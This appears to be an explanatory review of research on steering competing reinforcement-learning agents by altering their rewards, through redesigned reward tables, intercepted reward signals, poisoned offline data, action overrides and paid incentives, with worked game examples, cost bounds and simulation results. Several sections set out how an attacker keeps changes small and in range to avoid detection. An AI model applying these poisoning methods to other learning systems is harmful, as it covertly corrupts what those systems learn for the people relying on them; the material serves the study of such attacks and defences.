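# Controlling Other Learning Agents in Competitive Games by Changing Their Rewards

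## What does it mean to change another agent's reward?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, takes an action, observes the result and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. The rule that produces the reward is called the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes it as typically a program on a nearby computer that converts information about the state of the world into a single number.

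During training, the agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates what the agent should achieve, defined by the reward function, from how it achieves it, which is the policy. Anyone who can edit the reward function can therefore change the agent's behaviour without editing its policy directly, and often without knowing much about its learning algorithm. Reward tampering means changing the rewards an agent learns from, against the intention of whoever set them. The security literature calls this reward poisoning when it happens during training.

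The effect of changing an agent's reward is harder to predict when several competing agents learn at once, because each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others are changing their behaviour too. Game theory provides the terms for describing the behaviour they end up with.

### Games as tables of rewards

A game consists of some players, the actions open to each, and a reward for every player under every combination of actions. For two players all of this fits in a table. Here is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and with the row player's reward first in each cell:

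| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero because one player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. A general-sum game doesn't have that restriction, so its players may have some interests in common. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) uses a version in which two prisoners lose 2 each if both stay silent and 4 each if both inform on the other. If only one informs, the informer loses 1 and the silent prisoner loses 5.

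Informing is a dominant action in this game, meaning it is better for a player than staying silent whatever the other player does. A player who informs loses 1 instead of 2 if the other player stays silent, and 4 instead of 5 if the other player informs. Rock-paper-scissors has no dominant action, since every throw loses to another throw.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to inform. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for each player to throw rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. An equilibrium is strict if any player who switches alone does worse. Mutual informing is strict, because a prisoner who alone goes silent loses 5 instead of 4. The rock-paper-scissors equilibrium is not strict, because every throw averages 0 against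 an opponent who mixes evenly, so a player who switches to always throwing rock does no better or worse. A tamperer will usually prefer a strict equilibrium, since players have no reason to stay in one they can leave without doing worse.

Learning agents mostly do not compute equilibria. They play, collect rewards and adjust, and the usual measure of how well they do it is regret: how much worse an agent did over time than the best single action would have done in hindsight. If a_t is the learner's action in round t and b_t the opponent's, then after T rounds

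regret = (the largest value, over single actions a, of Σ r(a, b_t)) − Σ r(a_t, b_t).

Suppose an opponent throws rock six times in ten rounds, and paper and scissors twice each. Always throwing paper would have won six rounds, tied two and lost two, for a total of 4, more than any other constant throw. A learner who scored 1 over those rounds has a regret of 3. The comparison takes the opponent's throws as given, although a real opponent facing constant paper would soon have switched to scissors. Ma and colleagues point out that regret is therefore not a full counterfactual.

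A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero as play goes on. Its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. For EXP3.P, the algorithm Ma and colleagues use in their simulations, expected regret grows at most like the square root of the number of rounds, so ignoring constants, the bound is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. The players in those simulations see only their own rewards, not the table or what the opponent threw.

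A Markov game can model a contest with more than one stage. The players' joint actions decide both their rewards and the next situation, as in a match where the winner of the first throw plays the second for double stakes. Each situation has its own reward table, and an agent has to weigh its immediate reward against the position it will be in next. A Markov game with only one stage is a single reward table, and *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) begins its analysis with that case.

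### What a tamperer can change

Suppose someone wants both players in rock-paper-scissors to throw rock every time. That combination of actions is the target outcome. Changing one rule so that rock beats paper would be enough. Rock then beats both other throws and ties with itself, so a player who switches from rock while the opponent stays with it sees their payoff drop from 0 to −1, and rock against rock becomes a strict equilibrium. The tamperer can make this change in several places, with rather different consequences.

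The most direct way to change another agent's reward is to change the reward function itself. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, imagine an administrator, such as a new chief executive or tournament organiser, who takes over a running system, keeps the players and their actions, and issues a new reward table before play starts. Everyone then plays the new game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the new table could make rock beat paper.

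A tamperer may instead leave the rules alone and alter the reward signal on its way to the agent. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attacker who sits between the agents and their environment, sees every action and reward, and can replace a reward before the agent receives it. A player who throws paper against rock has won, but receives −1. The agent's data contain no sign of an attacker, so the agent treats −1 as the result of its throw and learns what it would have learned under the edited rules. An auditor who inspected the reward function would find it unchanged. The attacker can also vary the false reward from one round to the next, which Han and colleagues rule out for their administrator.

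Some agents learn only from a fixed set of records of past play, which is called offline learning, and an attacker can edit the rewards in those records. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022), the agents estimate the game from the edited data and work out their policies from that estimate. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) describes a similar attack, which edits as little data as possible to make the attacker's chosen equilibrium the only one in the game the victims infer. The edits don't change the real game. If two agents learned from edited records to always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, a third player who knew the real rules could still beat them both with paper.

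In an action override, the tamperer replaces the action an agent chose with another before it takes effect, but leaves the game's rewards unchanged. If the agent chooses paper against rock and the tamperer substitutes scissors, the agent loses. It has no record of the substitution, so it learns that paper loses to rock. An override can therefore also teach a false lesson, but only through rewards that the true game gives for some action. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reviews earlier research on attacks against single learners, including attacks on stored data, on the reward signal and on actions.

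### Who the tamperer can be

Most of the theory assumes an outsider who does not play. The outsider may mean well, as in Ma and colleagues' example of the volunteer's dilemma, in which a volunteer gets 0, a player who leaves the job to someone else gets 1, and everybody loses 10 if nobody volunteers. Left alone, the players tend towards outcomes in which some of them free-ride, and a designer might want to change the rewards so that all volunteer. A third party might also want to make an unfair game fair, as Wu and colleagues suggested in 2023. The malicious outsiders in this literature are hypothetical, such as someone who interferes with traffic so that autonomous vehicles behave abnormally, or who feeds false information about the economy to the agents that invest in it. The same mathematics describes the helpful designer and the attacker, so a theorem about one holds for the other.

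A rival player has less control, since it normally cannot edit the reward table. But every player's action helps decide which cell of the table the others' rewards come from. If a rival keeps playing scissors, rock earns 1 every time, and a learner playing against it will drift towards rock. The rival has changed the rewards the learner receives without changing the reward function, but it has had to lose rounds to do so. Ma and colleagues leave open the problem of a designer who is one of the players, knows more than the rest and is willing to lose on purpose.

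An agent's owner can also change its reward. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who use no-regret learners to bid or trade for them and must tell the learners what each outcome is worth. One example is a variant of matching pennies, a game in which each player picks one of two sides. The first player wins if the picks match, and the second wins if they differ. Each win or loss counts 1, except that one of the first player's wins is worth 2 and one of the second player's is worth 3. If both owners report the true values, the first earns 1/5 per round on average. If the first owner instead reports a value of 1 for the win worth 2, that average rises to 1/3, measured by the true values.

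The first agent's mix of actions stays the same, even though it is now optimising for the wrong rewards. Its owner gains because the second agent plays differently. With truthful reports, the second agent plays the side where the first player can win 2 only two fifths of the time, since playing it more often would draw the first agent towards the larger win. Once the first agent's reward for that win is smaller, the pull is weaker, so the second agent plays that side half the time and the owner collects the true 2 more often. This is tampering only in an extended sense, as owners are entitled to set their own agents' rewards, but it belongs here because it is meant to change how somebody else's agent behaves.

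All of these differ from the problem Everitt and colleagues analyse, in which an agent interferes with its own reward process to get high reward without doing the intended task. A tamperer in a game tries to make other agents behave in a certain way, and those agents may well end up with less reward than before.

### Two ways to count the size of a change

A tamperer generally wants to change as little as possible, to save money or to escape notice. How little is enough depends on what one counts. Table cost is the total change made to all entries of the reward table, whether or not anyone ever plays them. Played cost is the total change made to rewards that agents actually received during play. Write r for the original reward and r′ for the changed one, let a run over all combinations of actions, and let a_t now be the combination that the players choose in round t:

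table cost = Σ over all a of |r′(a) − r(a)|

played cost = Σ over rounds t of |r′(a_t) − r(a_t)|

With several players, the total cost is the sum of their individual costs. In a zero-sum game, counting one player's rewards is enough because the other player's rewards are the negatives of those.

Letting rock beat paper changes the row player's reward by 2 in two cells of the table, rock against paper and paper against rock. The total size of the changes to the table is 4, however many rounds are played. The total size of the changes to the rewards received during play starts at 0 and grows whenever rock meets paper. While both players still choose evenly among the three moves, this happens in two rounds out of nine, adding 4/9 per round on average. Once both have settled on rock, the total stops growing because the reward for rock against rock is still 0.

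The two measures can also rank the same pair of changes differently. Han and colleagues give an example of a zero-sum game with two actions each, where the row player's rewards are 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row. To make top-left a strict equilibrium, the tamperer has to make the row player prefer top to bottom when the column player chooses left. It can either raise the top-left reward from 0 to 1 or lower the bottom-left reward from 0 to −1, and the table cost is 1 either way. But the players will spend nearly all their time in the top-left cell, so the first change costs the tamperer 1 in almost every round. The second costs something only when the row player plays bottom, which a no-regret learner does in a shrinking share of rounds.

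The right count depends on the application, as Ma and colleagues say. A designer who needs a committee to approve new rules has to defend every altered entry, including those that never come up. A designer who uses subsidies pays only the ones that players claim. Ma and colleagues mostly count only the changes that take effect in play, while Han and colleagues count every altered entry, so a change that is small by one paper's measure may be large by the other's.

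Liu and Lai extend played cost to cover overridden actions. Each overridden action counts 1, and each altered reward counts by the size of the alteration, with all original rewards between 0 and 1. They call an attack efficient and successful if both this total and the number of times agents depart from the target grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that both become negligible per step. For stored data, Wu and colleagues add up the changes to all recorded rewards. If an entry appears 500 times in the records, shifting its average reward by 1 therefore takes a total change of at least 500.

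Often the tamperer must also use in-range rewards, which are values that the original game could give. In rock-paper-scissors these are −1, 0 and 1, so a player who receives a reward of 7 or 0.3 has good reason to suspect tampering. Keeping changes small does not guarantee that rewards stay in range, since even a tiny change can produce a value that the game never gives.

### From the reward to the outcome

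A single agent's rewards determine its behaviour fairly directly. Some deterministic policy is always best under the changed rewards, and a competent learner will find it or something equally good. An attacker can still fail, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) attempts to characterise exactly when an attack can work for one mathematically convenient class of single-learner problems.

A game may have no deterministic equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors, or it may have several. In the three-player volunteer's dilemma, each outcome with a lone volunteer is an equilibrium. If a tamperer makes the target only one of several equilibria, the players may choose another. Wu and colleagues therefore require the target to be the only equilibrium of the changed game, so that players reach it whatever method they use to solve the game.

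That requirement applies to players who know the game and can solve it. Agents that learn from their own rewards over repeated rounds may take a long time to reach the solution. The tamperer may also face limits on cost and range, a rival with other plans, or an overseer who compares the rewards with a clean copy. Most of what researchers know about these situations comes from theorems and from simulations of small games. The question throughout is when changing the rewards lets the tamperer control the outcome.

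## Why do learners settle on an outcome someone else has chosen?

Ma and colleagues give a method that works on any group of no-regret learners and for almost any target outcome. The designer leaves the reward for the target outcome unchanged and alters the other rewards so that each player's part in the target becomes a dominant action, better than every alternative by at least a fixed margin. The learners then settle on the target without further intervention, because an agent cannot keep its regret low if it keeps choosing an action that is worse every time.

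Ma and colleagues write their results in terms of losses, which players try to keep small. A loss of 2 is a reward of −2, and flipping the signs changes nothing else.

### The prisoner's dilemma, redesigned

Suppose a mafia boss wants both prisoners to stay silent. In the original game, informing is the dominant action:

| | Silent | Inform |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | −2, −2 | −5, −1 |
| **Inform** | −1, −5 | −4, −4 |

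Ma and colleagues replace it with this one:

| | Silent | Inform |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | −2, −2 | −1.5, −2.5 |
| **Inform** | −2.5, −1.5 | −4, −4 |

Only two of the four cells differ. A prisoner who informs on a silent partner used to lose 1 and now loses 2.5, while the partner's loss drops from 5 to 1.5. Silence is now better than informing by 0.5 if the other prisoner is silent (−2 against −2.5) and by 2.5 if the other prisoner informs (−1.5 against −4), which makes it the dominant action.

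The same construction works for any number of players. Let M be the number of players, let d be the number of them who play their part of the target in outcome a, and let r_i* be player i's original reward at the target outcome. The new rewards are

r′_i(a) = r_i* + (1 − d/M)·ρ, if player i plays its part of the target,

r′_i(a) = r_i* − (d/M)·ρ, if it plays anything else.

The constant ρ measures how much room the designer has. Every r_i* must lie at least ρ below the highest reward in the original game and at least ρ above the lowest, so that all new rewards stay within that range. When everyone plays the target, d equals M and player i's reward stays at r_i*. A player who switches to its part of the target raises d by one and gains a margin of (1 − 1/M)·ρ, whatever the others do.

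In the prisoner's dilemma, the target reward of −2 is 1 below the top of the range, so ρ is 1 and the margin is 0.5. On its own, the formula would also give two informers −2 each. But Ma and colleagues add a correction that keeps the original reward wherever it already favours the target more strongly than the new one would, so two informers still get −4 each.

### From low regret to few wrong actions

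Call the margin m, and suppose a player chooses something other than its part of the target in N of T rounds. In each of those rounds it earned at least m less than the target action would have earned, and in the other rounds it played the target action anyway. Always playing the target action would therefore have brought it at least m·N more than it got, so its regret is at least m·N, and

N ≤ regret / m.

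A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so N, the number of times it chooses wrongly, does too. A learner with a regret of 500 after 10,000 rounds and a margin of 0.5 can have chosen wrongly at most 1,000 times, or in 10 per cent of rounds. If its regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches 5,000 after a million rounds, which allows at most 10,000 wrong choices, or 1 per cent. A round misses the target when at least one player chooses wrongly, so the number of missed rounds is at most the sum of the players' wrong choices.

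The argument does not depend on how the learner picks its actions. Regret is calculated with the opponents' moves held fixed, leaving out how they would have reacted to a different action, but this does not matter here because the target action is better against every combination of their moves.

Low regret leads learners to a particular outcome only if every other choice adds to their regret. Dominance ensures that it does, but a strict equilibrium does not. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses a version of the stag hunt, in which each of two players hunts either stag or hare. Two stag hunters get 1 each and two hare hunters get 0.6 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 0.7. Both hunting stag is a strict equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare, since a player who switches to stag alone drops from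 0.6 to 0. Two learners who hunt hare in every round therefore have no regret.

Better learners are easier to control. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows this for a bandit, a single learner that repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward for the action it picked. The attacker gives the worst possible reward whenever the learner picks anything but the target action, and otherwise leaves the reward alone. If the target's own reward always stays some distance above the worst value, the number of non-target picks and the total change to the rewards are both at most proportional to the learner's regret bound. A smaller regret bound therefore means a smaller limit on how often the learner picks other actions and how much the attacker has to change the rewards.

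The effect is stronger still when each action's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution, because some algorithms' regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), an earlier study of single learners, found that the total change the attacker makes to the rewards is then logarithmic too. It describes an attacker who knows the average rewards and lowers the rewards of every action except the one the attacker wants chosen. Between 10,000 and 10 million rounds, a logarithm less than doubles, while a square root grows about 32 times.

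### Why the changes cost little

The played cost can be low even when the redesigned table is very different from the original. Rounds that hit the target add nothing to it, because the target reward is unchanged. Each other round adds at most a fixed amount, and the regret argument has shown that such rounds become rare. The total played cost therefore grows no faster than the learners' regret, and the average per round shrinks to zero.

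In the prisoner's dilemma, a round in which just one prisoner informs costs the mafia boss 5, because the boss changes one reward by 3.5 and the other by 1.5. Rounds in which both prisoners do the same thing cost nothing. The boss relies heavily on a penalty that the prisoners rarely incur once they have learned to avoid it. The table cost is 10 from the start and does not fall as they learn. Finding the smallest table cost that would work is a separate problem.

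### How fast it happens

Ma and colleagues simulated these games with learners running EXP3.P and averaged five trials for each length of play. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they tried two games in which the designer means well. One is a three-player volunteer's dilemma in which the target is for everyone to volunteer. Under the new rewards, a player who doesn't volunteer when the other two do gets −2/3 instead of 1, and a lone volunteer gets 2/3 instead of 0.

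The other is a tragedy of the commons, in which two farmers share a pasture and each may graze up to 15 sheep. The price of a sheep is √(30 − G), where G is the total number grazing. In equilibrium, each farmer grazes 12 sheep and earns about 29.4. If both grazed 10, each would earn about 31.6, and the designer makes 10 sheep each the target.

The table gives the share of rounds in which all players played the target, with the designer's average cost per round in brackets.

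| Rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Tragedy of the commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% (0.71) | 60% (0.98) | 41% (9.4) |
| 100,000 | 94% (0.28) | 82% (0.44) | 77% (4.2) |
| 1 million | 98% (0.09) | 94% (0.15) | 92% (1.4) |
| 10 million | 99% (0.03) | 98% (0.05) | 98% (0.5) |

The costs are not comparable across games because the rewards are on different scales. The differences in speed fit the theory, in which the limit on missed rounds rises with the number of players, the number of actions, and the range of rewards relative to the margin. That range is 8 times the margin in the prisoner's dilemma and 16.5 times in the volunteer's dilemma, which also has a third player. The farmers each have 16 actions instead of two.

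The theorem guarantees much less than the simulations achieved. With the constants that Ma and colleagues give for EXP3.P, the limit on missed rounds in the prisoner's dilemma is about 124 times the square root of the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds the limit is more than 12,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the simulated prisoners were already silent together 85 per cent of the time. For 10 million rounds the limit is about 4 per cent of rounds, while the simulated prisoners missed roughly 1 per cent.

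The designer's total spending also grows while the average per round falls. In the prisoner's dilemma, 0.71 per round over 10,000 rounds comes to about 7,000, and 0.03 per round over 10 million rounds comes to roughly 300,000. The total would matter to a designer with a fixed sum to spend.

The prisoners each lose 2 under the mafia boss's rewards, instead of the 4 they would have lost without them. Whether players gain or lose depends on which target the designer picks.

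### A target in which one player always loses

The recipe fails when the target gives some player the best or worst reward in the game. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the target is for the row player to throw rock and the column player to throw paper. The row player loses every round and gets −1. To make rock dominant without changing that −1, the designer would have to lower the row player's rewards for paper and scissors below −1, which is already the lowest reward in the game.

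Ma and colleagues get around this by changing the target reward as well, by less and less as play goes on. They build two tables. The starting table uses the recipe above with a target reward of 0 for both players, which leaves room on either side. The final table has −1 for the row player and 1 for the column player in every cell, so that it makes no difference what anyone throws. In round t the players face a weighted average of the two tables, with a weight of

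w_t = t^(α + ε − 1)

on the starting table. Here α is the exponent in the learners' regret bound, which is 1/2 for EXP3.P, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 − α that the designer chooses. With ε at 0.3, the weight is 1 in the first round, 0.25 in round 1,000 and 0.04 in round 10 million. The row player's rewards then change as follows, and the column player's are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

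| Row player's throw | Column player's throw | Round 1 | Round 1,000 | Round 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper (target) | 0 | −0.75 | −0.96 |
| Paper or scissors | Paper | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.98 |
| Rock | Rock or scissors | 0.5 | −0.62 | −0.94 |
| Paper or scissors | Rock or scissors | 0 | −0.75 | −0.96 |

Rock always gives the row player the highest reward, by a margin of 0.5 at the start and about 0.02 at the end. By then every throw loses nearly the full amount, and the row player chooses rock because it loses slightly less. Under the real rules it could have beaten paper with scissors, but the rewards it receives don't reflect that.

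A shrinking margin is good enough if it shrinks slowly. If m is the margin in round 1, the margin in round T is m·w_T, and it was at least that large in every earlier round. A player who has chosen wrongly N times therefore has a regret of at least N·m·w_T. If its regret is at most C·T^α for some constant C, then

N ≤ C·T^α / (m·w_T) = (C/m)·T^(1 − ε),

which is a vanishing share of T rounds.

The designer now changes rewards in rounds that miss the target and also, slightly, in rounds that hit it. The total change grows like T^(1 − ε) over the missed rounds and like T^(α + ε) over the rounds that hit the target. A larger ε makes the players comply sooner but keeps the target reward away from its original value for longer. The overall total grows most slowly when ε is (1 − α)/2. For EXP3.P, that is 1/4, and the total grows like T^(3/4). Leaving constants aside, that is about 178,000 for 10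 million rounds, compared with about 3,200 for the square-root growth of the simpler design. Ma and Zhou get the same exponent for a single learner. They also prove that an attack designed without knowledge of the learner's algorithm must change the rewards by a total of at least the order of T^α. Their own attack matches this bound when the target's reward stays clear of the worst value. In the harder case, there is a gap between the lower bound of T^(1/2) and their attack's T^(3/4).

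In simulation, with ε at 0.3, the players threw rock against paper in 34, 60, 76 and 88 per cent of rounds for the same four lengths of play. The average cost per round fell from 1.7 to 1.2, 0.73 and 0.40. Players who throw at random would hit this target in one round in nine, so the effect is clear even at 10,000 rounds, but it develops much more slowly than in the other games. The ε with the lowest cost in these runs was between 0.3 and 0.4 rather than 0.25. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the runs being too short, and in longer runs of up to 100 million rounds, this value moved towards 0.25.

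The original game never gives rewards like −0.62, so Ma and colleagues also tried a version that gives only wins and losses, drawn at random with odds that produce the intended average. For an average of −0.75, the player gets −1 with probability 7/8 and 1 with probability 1/8. The results were nearly the same, at 35, 59, 75 and 88 per cent. However, both players may now receive a win for the same round, so their rewards no longer always add up to zero.

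### When the designer can only pay

A benevolent designer may be unable to lower anyone's reward. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who can only add payments to the original rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. In one-stage games, the mediator pays each player a small bonus for playing its part of the target, and a further 1 if it does so while another player doesn't. The extra 1 covers anything a player could lose by sticking to the target when others don't, so the target action beats every alternative by at least the bonus, whatever the other players do. Once everyone complies, the mediator pays only the bonuses, which it can set lower the longer the game will run. If the players' regret grows like √T over T rounds, the average payment and the distance from the target both fall like T^(−1/4).

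Promises of payment that cost nothing once the players comply can secure an outcome only if it is already an equilibrium of the original game, as Monderer and Tennenholtz observed in 2004. For example, if two prisoners are staying silent and each could gain 1 by informing, a mediator who cannot impose penalties would have to pay each of them at least 1 in every round to keep them silent. The mafia boss avoids these payments by punishing prisoners who inform.

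No fixed total budget is enough to steer learners, even when the target is an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two players who should coordinate on a better outcome but are used to a worse one, which is also an equilibrium. The players stay with the worse outcome unless the payments on offer stop it from being an equilibrium, in which case they play something that earns them more than 1/2 in payments. A mediator with a budget of 100 can afford this fewer than 200 times, after which the players return to the worse outcome permanently. They still count as no-regret learners, because a square-root regret bound allows a few hundred bad rounds in a long game. So the low average cost in these results is about as much as a designer can hope for, and the total cost has to keep growing.

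Steering is harder in games with several stages when the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make, because it cannot tell what a player would have done in situations that never came up and so cannot reward it for that. For any fixed cap on the payment per round, Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which the mediator cannot bring the players to the best equilibrium, even if they have no regret. The mediator can steer them if the cap grows with the number of rounds, T, roughly as T^(1/8), but the average payment and the distance from the target then fall only like T^(−1/8).

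### What the designer has to know

Ma and colleagues assume that the designer knows the whole original reward table and how fast the learners' regret grows, but their basic formula uses only the rewards at the target and the highest and lowest rewards in the game. Ma and Zhou's attacker doesn't know the rewards in advance, but it sees each one before the learner does and can overwrite it.

Ignorance is a bigger problem for a designer who pays people or programs with preferences of their own, because it is adding to a reward it cannot see and doesn't know how large a payment would change an agent's choice. Raising the payment until the agent switches is an unreliable way to find out, since a no-regret learner reacts to its whole history and may switch late. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having the payer run a no-regret algorithm too,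 which chooses payments to keep the agent's total reward as low as possible. The two algorithms balance out when the payments exactly offset the agent's preferences and leave it indifferent between its actions, so the average payments reveal those preferences. The number of rounds needed grows polynomially with the size of the game and with the square of the precision required.

Yorulmaz and Başar return to testing fixed payments individually. Their mediator offers a payment for one action over many rounds. If the agent takes that action at least three quarters of the time, the payment was roughly enough to make up for the action's disadvantage. If the agent takes it at most a quarter of the time, the payment was too small. Repeating the test with pairs of payments narrows down the disadvantage, while large payments to the other players keep their actions fixed. Yorulmaz and Başar combine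 this test with steering and show that the average payment still shrinks to zero, though only at a rate of about T^(−1/8). In 20 simulated runs of the stag hunt, the players followed the mediator's recommendations almost at once, but the mediator took much longer to learn to recommend stag. They acknowledge that this was an easy case because hunting stag together was already an equilibrium.

Each price test comes with a new label, and the players must treat every label as a separate learning problem, with no memory of earlier payments. This is a strong assumption, and Yorulmaz and Başar list replacing it with a more standard one as future work.

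Steering learners is much harder without payments. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a player who doesn't know a learner's rewards and can influence it only through its own moves. Whatever method that player uses, some no-regret learner will prevent it from getting the result it could have had if it had known those rewards.

### Learners that keep learning and believe their rewards

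Changing rewards can steer only agents that are still learning when the changes begin. An agent with a fixed policy does not respond to new rewards, and one that has already been learning for a while may respond only after a long delay. Zhang and colleagues point out that if an agent has so far earned K more than the best single action would have, its regret is −K, and its no-regret guarantee then puts no limit on what it does in the next K rounds. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by having their designer start changing rewards in the first round.

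The learners must also treat the rewards they receive as genuine. As Ma and Zhou observe, a bandit algorithm's regret guarantee then still holds, but for the altered rewards, and this guarantee drives the learner to the target.

Some algorithms can keep their regret low, measured by the true rewards, even when an attacker interferes. This limits how much the learner loses, but the attacker may still be able to control its choices. In Ma and Zhou's example, one action is worse than another by 1/√T in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the difference is 0.01 per round, so a learner that always picks the worse action loses only 100 in total, which is within ordinary regret bounds. If a recommendation system chooses between two products that attract equally many clicks, a seller can get it to show only one without causing any regret.

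## How small a change decides a competitive game?

The mafia boss changed the prisoners' rewards by a total of 10, which is more than the result requires. In the original game, silence is worse than informing by 1, whether the other prisoner stays silent or informs. To make silence better by 0.5, the boss has to shift the comparison by 1.5 in each case, which comes to 3 for each prisoner and 6 in total. The boss could lower the reward for informing on a silent partner from −1 to −2.5, as before, but raise the betrayed partner's reward from −5 to −3.5 instead of −1.5.

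As the margin shrinks to zero, the total change falls towards 4, but the prisoners may take longer to comply, because the limit on their wrong choices is their regret divided by the margin. If a reward can be any number, there is no smallest total change, since the boss can always reduce it by choosing a smaller margin.

Han and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their administrator a fixed list of permitted values, such as the grades A, B, C, D and F for employees, or −1, 0 and 1 in rock-paper-scissors. Because there are gaps between these values, the administrator can make one reward exceed another by setting it to the next value up, so there is a smallest change that works.

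The administrator starts with the old table R° and chooses both a target outcome a† and a new table R. Let V(a†) be what the target is worth to the administrator, and let Ω be the list of permitted values. The administrator's problem is to

maximise V(a†) − Σ over all a of |R(a) − R°(a)|

under two conditions: a† must be the only equilibrium of R, and every entry of R must belong to Ω.

The sum is the table cost. V can be unrelated to the players' own rewards, so the administrator may prefer an outcome that is bad for all of them. To solve the problem, the administrator finds the table with the lowest cost for each possible target and compares the results.

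### Three values in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, the row player's rewards describe the whole table. If a† and b† are now the two players' parts of the target, the target is a strict equilibrium when

R(a, b†) < R(a†, b†) < R(a†, b)

for every other row a and every other column b. The target entry has to be the highest in its column, so that the row player does worse by switching. It also has to be the lowest in its row, so that the column player, who wants this number to be low, does worse by switching too. The remaining entries make no difference. In a game with six actions each, the administrator has to check 11 of the 36 entries and can leave the other 25 alone.

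The condition contains three different numbers, so the administrator needs at least three permitted values. Three are always enough, because the administrator can put the middle value in the target cell, the highest value in the rest of its row and the lowest value in the rest of its column.

Matching pennies has only wins and losses. As long as its rewards stay zero-sum and in range, no administrator can make one pair of choices the game's only equilibrium.

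Rock-paper-scissors has exactly three values, so the target has to take the middle one, and the new rules must score it as a tie. Suppose the administrator wants the row player to throw paper and the column player to throw rock. The cheapest table that makes this the only equilibrium gives the row player these rewards:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | −1 (was 0) | −1 | 1 |
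| **Paper** | 0 (was 1) | 1 (was 0) | 1 (was −1) |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The row player's paper now ties with the column player's rock, and either player would lose by being the only one to switch throws. The table cost is 5, counting one player's rewards. It is 4 if the target is a pair of equal throws, which already tie. An administrator would therefore choose paper against rock over rock against rock only if it were worth at least 1 more.

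Ma and colleagues faced the same obstacle, which is why the reward of their always-losing row player could approach −1 but never reach it.

### Why learners cannot settle elsewhere

A strict equilibrium is enough to control the players in a two-player zero-sum game, unlike in the stag hunt, where the hunters could hunt hare forever without regret. Han and colleagues show that a strict equilibrium of such a game is also its only Nash equilibrium, its only correlated equilibrium and its only coarse correlated equilibrium.

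Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are patterns of play in which players' choices may be correlated. In a correlated equilibrium, no player could do better by replacing one action with another every time the first came up. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player could do better by using a single action throughout. The coarse version is the weakest of these requirements, and no-regret learners satisfy it in the long run.

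Han and colleagues argue from the value of the game, the average reward that the row player can guarantee against any opponent. Adding up the players' regrets leads to the same conclusion and also gives an upper bound on the number of wrong choices. Let v be the row player's reward at the target, and let m be the smallest gap between v and the other entries in the target's row and column. Suppose the row player makes N₁ wrong choices in T rounds and the column player makes N₂.

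If the row player had always played its part, it would have earned v when the column player complied and at least v + m when it did not, for a total of at least vT + m·N₂. If instead the column player had always played its part, the row player would have earned at most vT − m·N₁. What the row player actually earned cancels out when the two regrets are added, which leaves

regret₁ + regret₂ ≥ (vT + m·N₂) − (vT − m·N₁) = m·(N₁ + N₂).

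The number of wrong choices is at most the sum of the regrets divided by the margin m, even if neither player has a dominant action. In rock-paper-scissors with in-range rewards, m is at least 1. The list of permitted values therefore prevents the administrator from saving money by using a tiny margin that learners would take a very long time to detect.

### Finding the cheapest table

The reward the administrator sets at the target determines the rest of the table. Entries outside the target's row and column move to the nearest permitted value, or stay the same if they are already permitted. An entry in the target's column must be lower than the target's reward, so if its nearest permitted value is too high, it takes the highest permitted value below that reward. An entry in the target's row must be higher than the target's reward, so if its nearest permitted value is too low, it takes the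 lowest permitted value above that reward. The administrator repeats this for every possible reward at the target and keeps the table that differs least from the original.

The two-by-two game used earlier to compare the cost measures is an example. The row player's rewards are 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row. The permitted values are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the target is top-left.

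| Reward at the target | Bottom-left must be lower | Top-right must be higher | Table cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | No lower value exists | Stays at 2 | Impossible |
| 0 | Drops from 0 to −1 | Stays at 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Stays at 0 | Stays at 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Stays at 0 | No higher value exists | Impossible |

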